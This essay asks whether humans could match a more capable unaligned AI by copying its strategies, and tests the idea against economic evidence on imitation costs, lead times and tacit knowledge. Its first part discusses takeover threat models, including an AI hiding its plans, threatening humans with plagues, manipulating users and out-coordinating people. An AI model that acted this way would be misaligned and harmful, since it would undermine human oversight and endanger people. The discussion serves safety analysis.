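# Limits on copying a technological leader, and whether humans could match a more capable AI that way

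## The claim that humans could copy a more capable AI

Technological imitation is a follower's attempt to match a product, technique or ability that a leader had first. Firms copy their rivals' products, states copy each other's weapons, and poorer countries grow by adopting machines and methods that richer ones developed. Economists and historians have spent decades measuring how long imitation takes, how much it costs and how often it fails.

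The same idea matters in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that debate concerns unaligned AI, which does not pursue what the people it serves want. If such a system acquires some money, some computers and a few well-placed allies, how much humans eventually lose depends on whether it can then expand its holdings faster than they can expand theirs. One reason to expect that it can't is that humans could copy whatever it does. Paul Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*.

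### An argument from symmetry

The name comes from game theory. In certain two-player games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary opening move, then act as the second player and win with the same strategy. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, credit the argument to the mathematician John Nash, who used it to show that the first player can always win at Hex, a board game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of hexagons.

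A strategy-stealing proof shows that the first player has a winning strategy, but not what it is. Bodwin and Grossman showed that even when the proof guarantees a winning first move, finding it can be very hard. In a family of games that generalises Hex, the task is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof also doesn't involve watching an opponent or taking anything from one, which later confused some readers who came across the phrase "strategy stealing" in discussions of AI.

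Christiano took up an argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's game, many players each choose an action and then divide one unit of "shares", which represent control over future resources. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, their shares swap too. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the division. Taylor proved that, given the policies of everyone else, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one, can secure an expected (k − 1)/k of the shares whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

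In the proof, let k be 100, so that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the players and humans control 99%. The humans split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's, and every group draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the AI. The game does not distinguish between the 100 groups, so each can expect 1% of the influence, which gives the humans 99% in total. The 99 groups draw their actions independently and need no common secret plan. Taylor counted this as an advantage, since a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

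The guarantee is only proportional. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games, a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the shares. A coalition without a majority has no general guarantee of even a modest share.

Taylor also gave two caveats about the theorem's assumption that a follower can copy the leader. First, humans must know something about the AI's policy before they can copy it, and the theorem takes that policy as given. Second, the right action depends on one's situation. If the AI grows rich by buying a nearby mine, a group with no mine nearby can't gain by doing the same. Taylor therefore suggested treating each "action" as a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gaining resources, but added that it is not obvious how to interpret another agent's policy in that form.

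### Christiano's version

Christiano assumes, roughly, that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a counterpart strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Humans need this flexibility because, unlike the stock example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

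Christiano's clearest example is making money. An aligned AI, one that pursues what its users want, can do what an unaligned AI does to get rich, except that the proceeds go into a different bank account. Christiano thinks the same holds for most ways of gathering resources. He also treats the total resources available in the future as nearly fixed, which Taylor's theorem requires. Human decisions might bring space colonisation forward by decades, but the astronomical events that limit what anyone can reach take billions of years, so present choices mostly affect who gets how much.

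Other strategies are harder to copy. An agent may gain by working only with those who share its values. A rival can copy this if its own values are at least as common, but not if they are less common. Christiano also imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where some manoeuvre favours only one set of values. Humans might have to replace the parliament, and he is unsure whether even that would restore the symmetry.

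He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true", but that it is close enough for people to act as if it were and then study the exceptions. Readers of the forum where the post appeared were more doubtful. In a poll attached to the post, 23 of them estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. The median estimate was 28%, and only four were above 50%. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll shows little more than that the assumption was never regarded as settled.

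### Eleven exceptions, mostly about something else

Most of the post consists of eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The table sorts them by what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | The failure | Christiano's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Generations: people cannot reliably pass specific goals to their descendants | The most obvious failure in history, but a minor worry |
| Values | Institutions: organisations with some aims, such as short-term metrics, may work better than others | A real problem, smaller than AI alignment |
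| Values | Unequal persuasion: simple ideologies may win converts more easily than subtle values | More important than human fragility |
| Values | Recklessness: an agent that does not mind destroying the world can take risks that others refuse | Not a big deal |
| Values | Other preferences: humans spend on the present what an AI would invest in the future | Probably small, though he is not confident |
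| Fragility | Bodies: an AI can threaten humans with a plague or ruin the ecosystems they need | Extreme defences would work and almost certainly won't be necessary |
| Fragility | Manipulation: if an AI serves "whatever Paul wants", an enemy need only change what Paul wants | Potentially a huge liability, since people may refuse to isolate themselves |
| Bargaining | Threats: a tiny minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half | No strong view; possibly a big deal |
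| Bargaining | Unity: AIs with explicit goals may combine forces more easily than humans | Probably manageable |
| Ability | Alignment: humans can build clever AI but cannot make it serve them | The most important failure |
| Unclear | Simulations: some human influence may run through simulated civilisations | He gives it little thought |

Several of these exceptions are serious, including the one for threats. If 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the 1% can demand an even split by threatening to destroy everything, and the 99% gain nothing by making the same threat back. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, traced this failure to Taylor's requirement that the total be fixed, since the symmetry proof no longer applies once somebody can reduce the total. Differences in saving matter too. Christiano estimates that if an AI devoted all of its 1% to the future while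 humans devoted a tenth of their 99%, the AI might end up with about 10% of long-run influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly recover by taxing savers.

But in nearly every row, humans could carry out the AI's strategy if their values, bodies or bargaining position allowed it. The failure of alignment is the clear exception. If people can build very capable AI but cannot choose its goals, building it helps only those who happen to share its goals. Unity is nearly a second exception, since a well-coordinated coalition of AIs might be more efficient than quarrelling humans can be. Christiano's remedies for human disunity are institutional, either lotteries that concentrate influence in a few hands or rules for dividing what a joint venture produces.

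An undated essay, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, adds two obstacles that the list omits. Humans may be unable to form a concept of what the AI is doing, or they may understand it but be unable to carry it out. In the essay's example, a hedge fund accidentally gives a tenth of its money to a competitor. It can divide the rest into nine funds and have each imitate the competitor, but only if it can find out what the competitor does, which such firms keep secret, and employs people who can do the same. A fund without machine-learning engineers could not copy a competitor whose returns come from a machine-learning model.

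According to the essay, the two difficulties also trade off against each other. A fund that had the competitor's source code and data could run the strategy without engineers of that quality, but one that had only the description "do the best thing to make money" would already have to be very good.

### Wei Dai's objection and the reply

Wei Dai, who also writes on AI alignment, argued in the comments on the post that people sometimes cannot understand complex or subtle strategies, and cannot steal what they do not understand. An unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that its human rivals cannot observe or understand. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human can see that the program is getting into better positions, but knowing this does not help, and the only remedy is to let their own chess program make every decision.

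Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, and that he had never imagined it watching the unaligned AI and copying its moves. To him, successful alignment means having a procedure that works as well as the unaligned AI's and serves the aligned AI's users. Dai answered that "strategy matching" would then be a better name, and objected that the two AIs cannot literally run the same procedure, because an unaligned AI plans towards a fixed final goal while the aligned AI follows the nearer-term wishes of its users. Those users might fail to notice that some resource is valuable. Christiano thought that an AI that understood this argument would look for plans useful to many long-term goals, and so would do no worse than its rival. The two did not reach agreement.

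The reply to Dai works, but it supports a narrower claim than the word "stealing" suggests. It applies only to people who already have an aligned AI about as capable as the unaligned one. Dai's objection still holds for everyone else, because they have to learn from what the leader does.

### What a follower has to do

A follower that sets out to copy a leader has to do five things:

1. See what the leader does. A hedge fund hides its trades, and an unaligned AI would have at least as much reason to hide its plans.
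2. Reproduce it at a bearable cost. A follower that pays more for the copy than the copy earns falls further behind with each success.
3. Have the skills. Someone must be able to understand the strategy, carry it out and repair it when it breaks.
4. Own or obtain the assets that make it pay. AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched through large numbers of continuations, and a rival without the computing hardware could not have done the same.
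5. Arrive before the leader has moved on. *AI as Strategist*, a publication of Johns Hopkins University Press, describes AI agents trading dozens of moves a day and warns that human decision-makers may become "helpless observers". The authors call their evidence, a small number of queries to a few models, anecdotal.

How hard copying is depends on whether the follower wants to copy an output, a method or a capability. AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in the second game against Lee illustrates the difference. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, recalls that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake and saw its value only later. The move is an output. Any beginner can put a stone on the same point, but the position will be different in the next game and the stone may be worthless there. The method is how AlphaGo found the move,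 by combining a search through possible continuations with trained systems that proposed moves and valued positions. The capability is being able to keep producing such moves in positions nobody has seen, which requires the method, the hardware, and people or machines that can keep both working.

Copying an output can be enough, since anyone who reads a mathematical proof can use it, no matter who found it. A contest for long-run influence is different because the leader keeps producing new strategies, and a follower that has only the old ones must wait to copy the next. A follower can sometimes gain the capability itself by copying enough outputs, as when a developer trains one AI model on another's answers, but this has to be shown in each case.

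Whether copying works also depends on who is copying. Unaided humans must meet all five conditions with only their own perception, skills and speed. Humans with a weaker AI have help with each condition, but that help may fail where the stronger system is ahead. A weaker chess program, for example, can explain many of a stronger one's moves but will misjudge some of those that decide the game. Humans with an equally capable aligned AI hardly need to observe the leader, because their own system can find the strategies, but they still need the assets and need to have started in time. Christiano's assumption is most plausible for this last group, which has already caught up in AI capability, the respect that matters most. The assumption doesn't explain how a group that is behind could reach that point.

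### What firms and countries can show

No one has observed humans competing for long-run influence with an AI more capable than they are at everything. The best-documented followers are firms and countries that tried to copy a technological leader. They had strong motives to copy and faced the same five conditions, and researchers recorded their costs and delays. If well-funded engineers struggle to reproduce a rival's machine even when they share its makers' education and language, there is reason to doubt any argument based on the assumption that humans could copy a more capable AI.

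All of these cases involve gaps between humans, which weakens the comparison with AI. Brunnermeier distinguishes asymmetric information, where one party knows facts that the other lacks but both could describe them in the same terms, from what he calls asymmetric understanding, where one party acts on concepts that the other does not have and cannot translate. Rival firms almost always face the first, milder problem. Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and it is uncertain how far it will apply to future AI. To the extent that it does, copying a more capable AI will be harder than the human cases suggest.

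Selection bias has the same effect, because studies of imitation mostly cover firms that tried to copy a product and leave out those that judged it beyond their reach. The average cost and delay among firms that tried will therefore understate what a typical follower would face.

However, an AI system may be easier to copy than a firm because it consists largely of files, whereas much of a firm's know-how is in its employees' heads. A follower that obtained the files and had the hardware to run them could reproduce the capability exactly without understanding it, which no company has ever done with a competitor's workforce. Human followers may also have AI to help them copy, which the firms in the older studies lacked.

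### Stopping instead of copying

Humans might not have to copy. Christiano remarks at the end of his post that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Another of Taylor's theorems gives this idea some formal support. Taylor constructed symmetric games in which only the players who choose the most popular action receive anything. A majority that secretly agrees on a random action gets nearly all of the payoff, because outsiders can only guess the action. A large coalition can therefore get a proportional share by copying, and in some games it can get much more by acting together.

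Stopping an opponent has different requirements from copying one. A government can close a laboratory without having the skills or equipment to repeat its work. But it must notice the danger in time, and its members must agree to act. Christiano's own worries about unity and threats suggest that they might not. An AI that can already release a plague may also be able to deter any attempt to stop it. Stopping a rival depends on controlling most of the world's resources. A coalition that controls 99% of them can do this, but may lose the ability if it spends years trying and failing to match a faster-growing rival.

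## What it costs to imitate an innovation, and how long it takes

Economists had long argued that firms would have little reason to develop new products if rivals could copy them cheaply, but for decades hardly anyone tried to measure what copying cost. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and two co-authors made the first systematic attempt in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981). They collected figures from American manufacturers on what it took to imitate 48 new products legally.

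### What 48 products cost to copy

They defined imitation cost as everything a follower spends to develop its own version and bring it to market, including applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, investment in factories and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator holds a patent, the cost of inventing around it counts too. Imitation time runs from the start of the follower's own applied research, if it does any, to the day its version goes on sale. A follower that waits two years after the leader's launch and then copies the product in one year has an imitation time of one year, although it reaches the market three years after the leader.

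The products came from major firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries of the American Northeast. The economists picked them more or less at random from recent introductions. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. No one had yet imitated the other 14, so the innovating firm estimated how much an imitator would have to spend.

On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, but products varied widely. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* (1986) reports that the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products. The time ratio was below 40% or above 100% for about half, so some imitators took longer than the innovator had. Products that were more expensive to copy also tended to take longer to copy.

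For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products and processes. Its patents did not disclose this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it for some time.

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, identified three factors that explained much of the variation: the share of the innovator's spending that went on research, whether the product was a drug subject to US Food and Drug Administration rules, and whether it was a new use for a material patented by another firm. These factors probably matter because a follower can skip some of the research, since the leader's product already shows that the idea works, but can't skip a regulator's tests. If another firm holds the patent on the material, the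 follower has to reach an agreement with that firm or find a substitute.

Patents hindered imitation less than many people assume. The firms thought that a patent had raised the cost of imitating the median patented product by 11%. They estimated that a patent at least doubled the cost for six of 33 products. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to publish what it was keeping secret. Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their launch.

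If Mansfield's average held in a contest with an AI, a human group with equal resources, as Christiano assumes, could copy everything the AI did and have a third of its budget left. A group with half the AI's resources would have to choose which strategies to copy. Cost alone would therefore not defeat a group as rich as the AI, but delay might.

### What 650 research managers thought

The 48 products came from only four industries. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed 650 senior managers of research and development (R&D) in 130 lines of business, which are narrowly defined industries such as plastic materials or pumps. In what became known as the Yale survey, they asked each manager about typical experience in the industry, not about the manager's own firm, so that nobody had to reveal company practice.

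For one set of questions, the managers estimated how much it would cost and how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation, if the copy was to have a significant effect on the market. They gave the cost as a share of the innovator's R&D spending. Levin and his co-authors took the median answer in each industry. The table gives the number of industries, out of 127, whose median fell in each range.

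| New product | Up to 50% of the innovator's R&D cost | 51–75% | 76–100% | More than 100% | Timely duplication not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 30 | 12 |
| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 9 | 2 |
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

In a third of the industries, duplicating a major patented product either cost more than the innovator's R&D or was impossible in time to be useful. For a typical unpatented product, this was true in five industries, while more than half of the industries put the cost at 50% or less of the innovator's R&D. The figures for new manufacturing processes were similar. These percentages are not directly comparable with Mansfield's 65%, because his costs include factories and marketing, while the Yale figures are relative to R&D spending.

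The two middle rows matter more than the top one for competition with an AI, because a patent is a legal obstacle and an AI that gains influence by trading, persuading or planning will rarely have one. Respondents in only 11 of 127 industries thought that a major unpatented product would cost more to duplicate than the innovator's R&D or could not be duplicated in time. Major unpatented products were still harder to copy than typical ones. Respondents in 51 industries thought that duplicating a major one would cost more than 75% of the innovator's R&D or could not be done in time, compared with 20 industries for a typical one.

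The answers on time followed the same pattern. Respondents in 64 of 129 industries said duplicating a major patented product took one to three years. In 40 industries they said three to five years, and in 17 they said it took more than five years or could not be done in time. For a typical unpatented product, respondents in 85 industries said a year or less. In a few industries, including guided missiles and some kinds of industrial machinery, duplication was very expensive with or without a patent. Levin and colleagues attributed this to the products' complexity, which makes them hard to reverse-engineer.

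The managers also estimated how many firms in the same business could duplicate an innovation. For a major new product, managers in 73 of 129 industries said three to five, and those in another 27 said two or fewer. For a typical new product, the most common answer was six to ten.

Imitation is costly partly because a follower has to redo much of the work. The managers rated independent R&D as the most effective way to learn about a rival's new product, at 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Reverse engineering scored 4.8, licensing the technology 4.6, and conversations with the innovator's employees 3.6.

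These findings rest on the informed opinions of managers, who often disagreed even within one industry. They disagreed so much about cost that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level, although the differences in time mostly were. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, including many start-ups. But where the questions overlapped, the answers roughly matched the earlier results. For example, both studies found that patents raised the cost of imitation far more for drugs than for electronics.

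### How soon rivals find out

A follower can't begin until it knows there is something to copy. Mansfield examined this delay in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they learned in detail how a new product or process worked.

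Secrecy therefore gave these firms a head start of only months. Duplicating a product takes longer than finding out how it works. In the Yale survey, most industries needed one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented product. Building on a rival's knowledge can take longer still. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which traces the spread of ideas through citations, puts the usual lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations record when a firm uses an idea in published work, normally well after its staff have heard of it.

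Many leaks between firms come from people who give talks, chat with competitors or change jobs. An AI that needed few human helpers would have fewer people through whom information could leak. But humans who run the AI's computers can inspect its records and messages, which no firm can do to a rival. Whether they would learn about its plans sooner or later than Mansfield's firms learned about each other's depends on how well this monitoring works.

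### The shrinking lead

The evidence so far suggests that copying is slow, but other research suggests that it has become much faster. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long the first seller of a new product had the market to itself. For 46 major innovations, the average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first seller's cost advantage, and some of it to the growth of markets.

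Poletti, Engelland and Ling continued the series in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times* (2011). From new-product announcements in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1985 and 2004, they selected 630 products that they judged new to the world, then searched for the first rival announcement of each. The average time between the two announcements fell from 377 days at the start of the period to 171 days at the end. They also criticised the earlier sample for being small, consisting of products that had looked important in hindsight, and giving dates only to the nearest year.

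Their own sample has the opposite bias. Nearly half of the products that attracted a rival were food, drink, soap or cosmetics, and the authors left out medicines and cars because publicity before the launch made it hard to date the news. Copying times for products like detergent are a poor guide to how fast anyone could copy a jet engine. The figure for 2004 may also be too low, since a search that stopped at the end of that year would have missed rivals that appeared in 2005.

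Even so, both studies found a steep decline, and sampling is unlikely to explain all of it. It is less clear what the decline implies about copying. Suppose a rival starts work on the day of the leader's announcement and needs 70% of the leader's development time. It can be ready in 171 days only if the innovation took the leader about eight months or less to develop. If the innovation took longer, the rival must have started before the announcement or been working on the same idea independently.

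*Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective* (Balzano and Giachetti, 2026), a review of 40 studies, separates how quickly a firm can copy from when it chooses to start, since some firms prefer to wait and see how the first product sells. It also excludes cases in which two firms arrive at the same product by chance. Announcement and market entry dates cannot distinguish these possibilities. An innovator's lead may shrink because copying has become easier, or because more firms of similar ability are pursuing the same ideas at the same time. A follower that is well behind would benefit only if copying had become easier.

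Some evidence suggests that followers can become good at copying itself. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988), Mansfield found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American firms, but only when the innovation was based on technology from outside the firm.

### How many generations behind

Imitation time matters most when the leader keeps improving its product. For example, a leader might spend four years developing a product, launch it, and then release a new generation every year. A follower that starts on launch day and needs 70% of the leader's development time will finish its copy after 2.8 years. By then the leader is selling its third generation, so the follower is two generations behind. About ten weeks later, the leader releases its fourth generation and the follower is three behind.

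If the leader takes *D* years to develop a product, and a follower starts copying it *h* years before the launch and needs a fraction *r* of the leader's time, the copy appears *rD* − *h* years after the launch. Dividing this delay by the time between generations and rounding down gives the number of generations the follower is behind when its copy appears. Starting a year earlier shortens the delay by a year, as long as the follower can still work as fast.

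| When the follower starts | Time it needs | Arrival after the launch | Generations behind on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the launch | 2.8 years | 3.8 years | 3 |
| On launch day | 2.8 years | 2.8 years | 2 |
| One year before the launch | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1 |
| 2.5 years before the launch | 2.8 years | 0.3 years | 0 |
| 2.5 years before the launch, with no saving of time | 4 years | 1.5 years | 1 |

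The start 2.5 years before the launch comes from the leakage study. If the leader decides on the product at the beginning of its four years and the news reaches the follower 18 months later, 2.5 years remain before the launch. The follower could then arrive within four months of the leader if it still saved 30% of the time, but that is too generous, because there is no finished product to examine at that stage and much of the saving presumably comes from examining one. In the last row, the follower saves nothing and needs the full four years. It still arrives sooner than one that waited for the launch, but it has had to innovate for itself, knowing little more than that a rival considers the idea worth pursuing.

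To stay two or three generations behind, the follower must also start a new copy every year, and so run about three projects at once. With only one team, it would finish its first copy after 2.8 years, then start on the leader's third generation and release that copy at 5.6 years, when the leader would be selling its sixth.

The pace of the leader's releases matters as much as the follower's speed. If new generations came every three months, the follower that started on launch day would finish 11 generations behind, and one that started a year earlier would still be seven behind. The harm from being behind depends on how much each generation adds. A follower two generations behind may sell almost as many refrigerators as the leader, but fighter aircraft that far behind may lose every battle.

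### The products nobody copied

Selection bias makes copying look easier than it is in most of these averages. Imitation time is measured up to the date the copy goes on sale, so the averages leave out a follower that gives up after five years. Mansfield and his co-authors also found that rivals were more likely to enter within four years when imitation was cheap relative to innovation.

The effect can be large. For example, if ten products would cost 30%, 40%, 50% and so on up to 120% as much to imitate as the originals cost to develop, the average would be 75%. If firms attempted only the six at 80% or less, anyone who studied the copies would find an average of 55% and no case in which imitation cost more than innovation.

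Mansfield and his co-authors reduced this problem by including the 14 products without an imitator, but they had to rely on innovators' guesses about what an imitator would spend. Levin and his co-authors let managers answer that timely duplication was impossible. Poletti and colleagues found no imitator for a third of their 630 products, and the average lead they report, less than a year, excludes those products.

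Which followers are counted also biases the averages. If only three to five firms can duplicate a major innovation, the recorded costs are those of the best-equipped followers in the industry.

Some products went uncopied because they sold badly or because their market was too small for two firms. No one knows how many of the others were hard to copy, so no one can say how far the true average exceeds 65%.

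## Know-how that cannot be written down

Some of the products that Mansfield and his co-authors studied cost as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not disclose. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge. He thought it was too bound up with personal experience to be made fully explicit. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) gives the example of a master spinner demonstrating a spinning machine. Nobody could write down every movement of the spinner's hands, and the spinner may be unaware of some of them.

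The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) uses "tacit knowledge" more broadly. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, he counts knowledge as tacit if scientists can pass it on through personal contact but nobody has put it, or can put it, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. A follower may lack such knowledge for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes know-how is unpublished because its holder keeps it secret or a journal had no room for the details. The follower then has to get it through a visit, a licence, a recruit from the leader's staff or a spy.

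Other knowledge could be written down but isn't, because its holder doesn't realise that it matters or doesn't think to mention it. An experimenter may always do something a certain way without realising that the result depends on it, or she may know this but not tell a visitor who doesn't know to ask. Offering her money for her secrets won't help, because she isn't deliberately withholding anything. The follower has to watch her work, or wait until better science shows which details matter.

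Some knowledge cannot be put into words. An expert can see that a thread has too little grease, but there is no word for the right amount. People also speak their native language without knowing how they form its sentences. A follower can learn such things only through demonstration and practice, unless someone builds a device that makes the skill unnecessary, which Collins calls a "turnkey" method.

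### Building a laser from the papers

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the know-how for building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

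The laser suited his purpose because it clearly either worked or didn't. It was also cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built this kind of laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve links through which useful information had passed, and four of them involved someone moving for a long period. Everyone who taught the skill had practised it. Two scientists described failing to learn from people who had all the details but had never built a laser.

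Secrecy was part of the trouble. The laboratories competed for grants and prestige, and one scientist said he had always told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But visits to open laboratories often failed too, because the builders did not understand their own lasers. One builder had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. A second group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked.

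Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which of a leader's actions cause its success, and here the leader was uncertain too. Collins gave another example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone working from a correct circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

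Seven laboratories and one device are a small basis for a general rule. Collins thought the field was probably unusually good for illustrating his point, because it was new and experimental, so few of the scientists had learned the skills as students. Laboratories could also rediscover the missing knowledge. One British laboratory and one French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. A capable follower without a teacher can still experiment, but it then has to repeat the leader's mistakes.

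### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The sapphire case in Collins's 2001 article took much longer. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals could have a quality factor of 400 million. A crystal with a high quality factor loses energy slowly when it vibrates, so it rings for a long time. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a quality factor above about 50 million.

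In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks on a crystal he had left behind and tried 20 ways of suspending it, but reached only 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. He returned in 1999, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

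Some of what the Glasgow team learned from their Russian visitor could easily have gone into a paper. He hung the crystal on a very short thread and saved hours by using a poorer vacuum for trial runs. Other lessons were harder to write down. Braginsky's team had published the advice to put a fatty film, such as pork fat, between thread and crystal, but could not say exactly how much. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose, which in Glasgow worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

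The most important lesson the Glasgow physicists learned was patience. They had tended to accept a low reading after seeing it several times, while the Russian would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggests that experimenters should publish how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persist.

Lack of contact explains only part of the delay. The Cold War had also left Western physicists unsure how far to trust Russian results. In July 1999, an Australian group reported that it had reproduced those results independently.

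### Teaching a willing follower

Technology transfer takes work even when the leader wants it to succeed. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) measured the cost of moving manufacturing technology between plants in different countries by valuing all the resources that a successful transfer used. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977) used 20 projects based on American technology to estimate what it cost to set up a plant abroad more quickly. Faster projects cost more, and the added cost was greater when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. A follower trying to keep up with a fast-moving leader needs technology that is new and needs it quickly, so its transfer costs would be highest.

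The best measurement of what teaching adds to equipment comes from China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help build copies of its factories there. Each plant was supposed to receive Soviet machinery and Soviet experts, who would train its engineers, supervisors and technicians for about three years. Fires, railway accidents and interpreters who were slow to learn Chinese delayed the work. In July 1960, as relations broke down, the Soviet Union recalled its experts and stopped sending machines.

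*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses this interruption to compare 304 steel plants. By then, 98 had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and went on using old Chinese equipment. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, productivity, workforces and growth trends. Delays on the Soviet side largely determined which group a plant ended up in, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment.

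Machinery alone gave a temporary advantage. For the first two years, plants that received only machinery did not produce significantly more than plants that received neither machinery nor training. They were 12% ahead after seven years, but the lead then shrank and was no longer significant after 20. Plants that received both produced 7.9% more than the machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40. Productivity followed a similar course. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced their Soviet machines with modern ones.

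Three of the plants were meant to copy the same works in Volgograd. Baotou received both a furnace and instructors. Tangshan received only a furnace, and a fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. A visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had equally modern equipment, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping much of what they made.

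However, the Soviet experts also taught textbook subjects such as mathematics, physics, chemistry and statistical quality control, so not all of their training was tacit. Every plant that received training also received machinery, so the figures show only what training adds to good equipment.

### What books can do

If textbooks contain much of what instructors teach, a follower may be able to learn a good deal by reading. Juhász and colleagues present the best evidence for this. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Readers of Japanese were in a similar position, and Japanese lacked words for many of the machines.

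The Japanese government set out to change this. Its translators coined terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph. The government also issued dictionaries to encourage everyone to use the same terms, and it employed at least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Translators had put eight Western technical books into Japanese by 1860 and 608 by 1900. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, then rose to around 60% by 1896.

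To test whether the books had contributed, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of English technical manuals for each industry with the wording of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The closer the match, the more an industry had to gain from reading about British technology. In Japan between 1880 and 1910, an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth 1.2 points higher. Japan showed no such benefit before 1890, and regions without access to technical books in their own languages showed none on average.

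Besides using books, the Japanese government paid for students to go abroad and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of training. One purchasing agent said that Japan needed "a live machine", meaning an instructor, as well as a dead one. But the number of foreigners hired had peaked by 1875, years before exports took off, so instructors alone were not enough. Juhász and colleagues conclude that technical books in the local language may have been necessary for industrialisation but were not sufficient.

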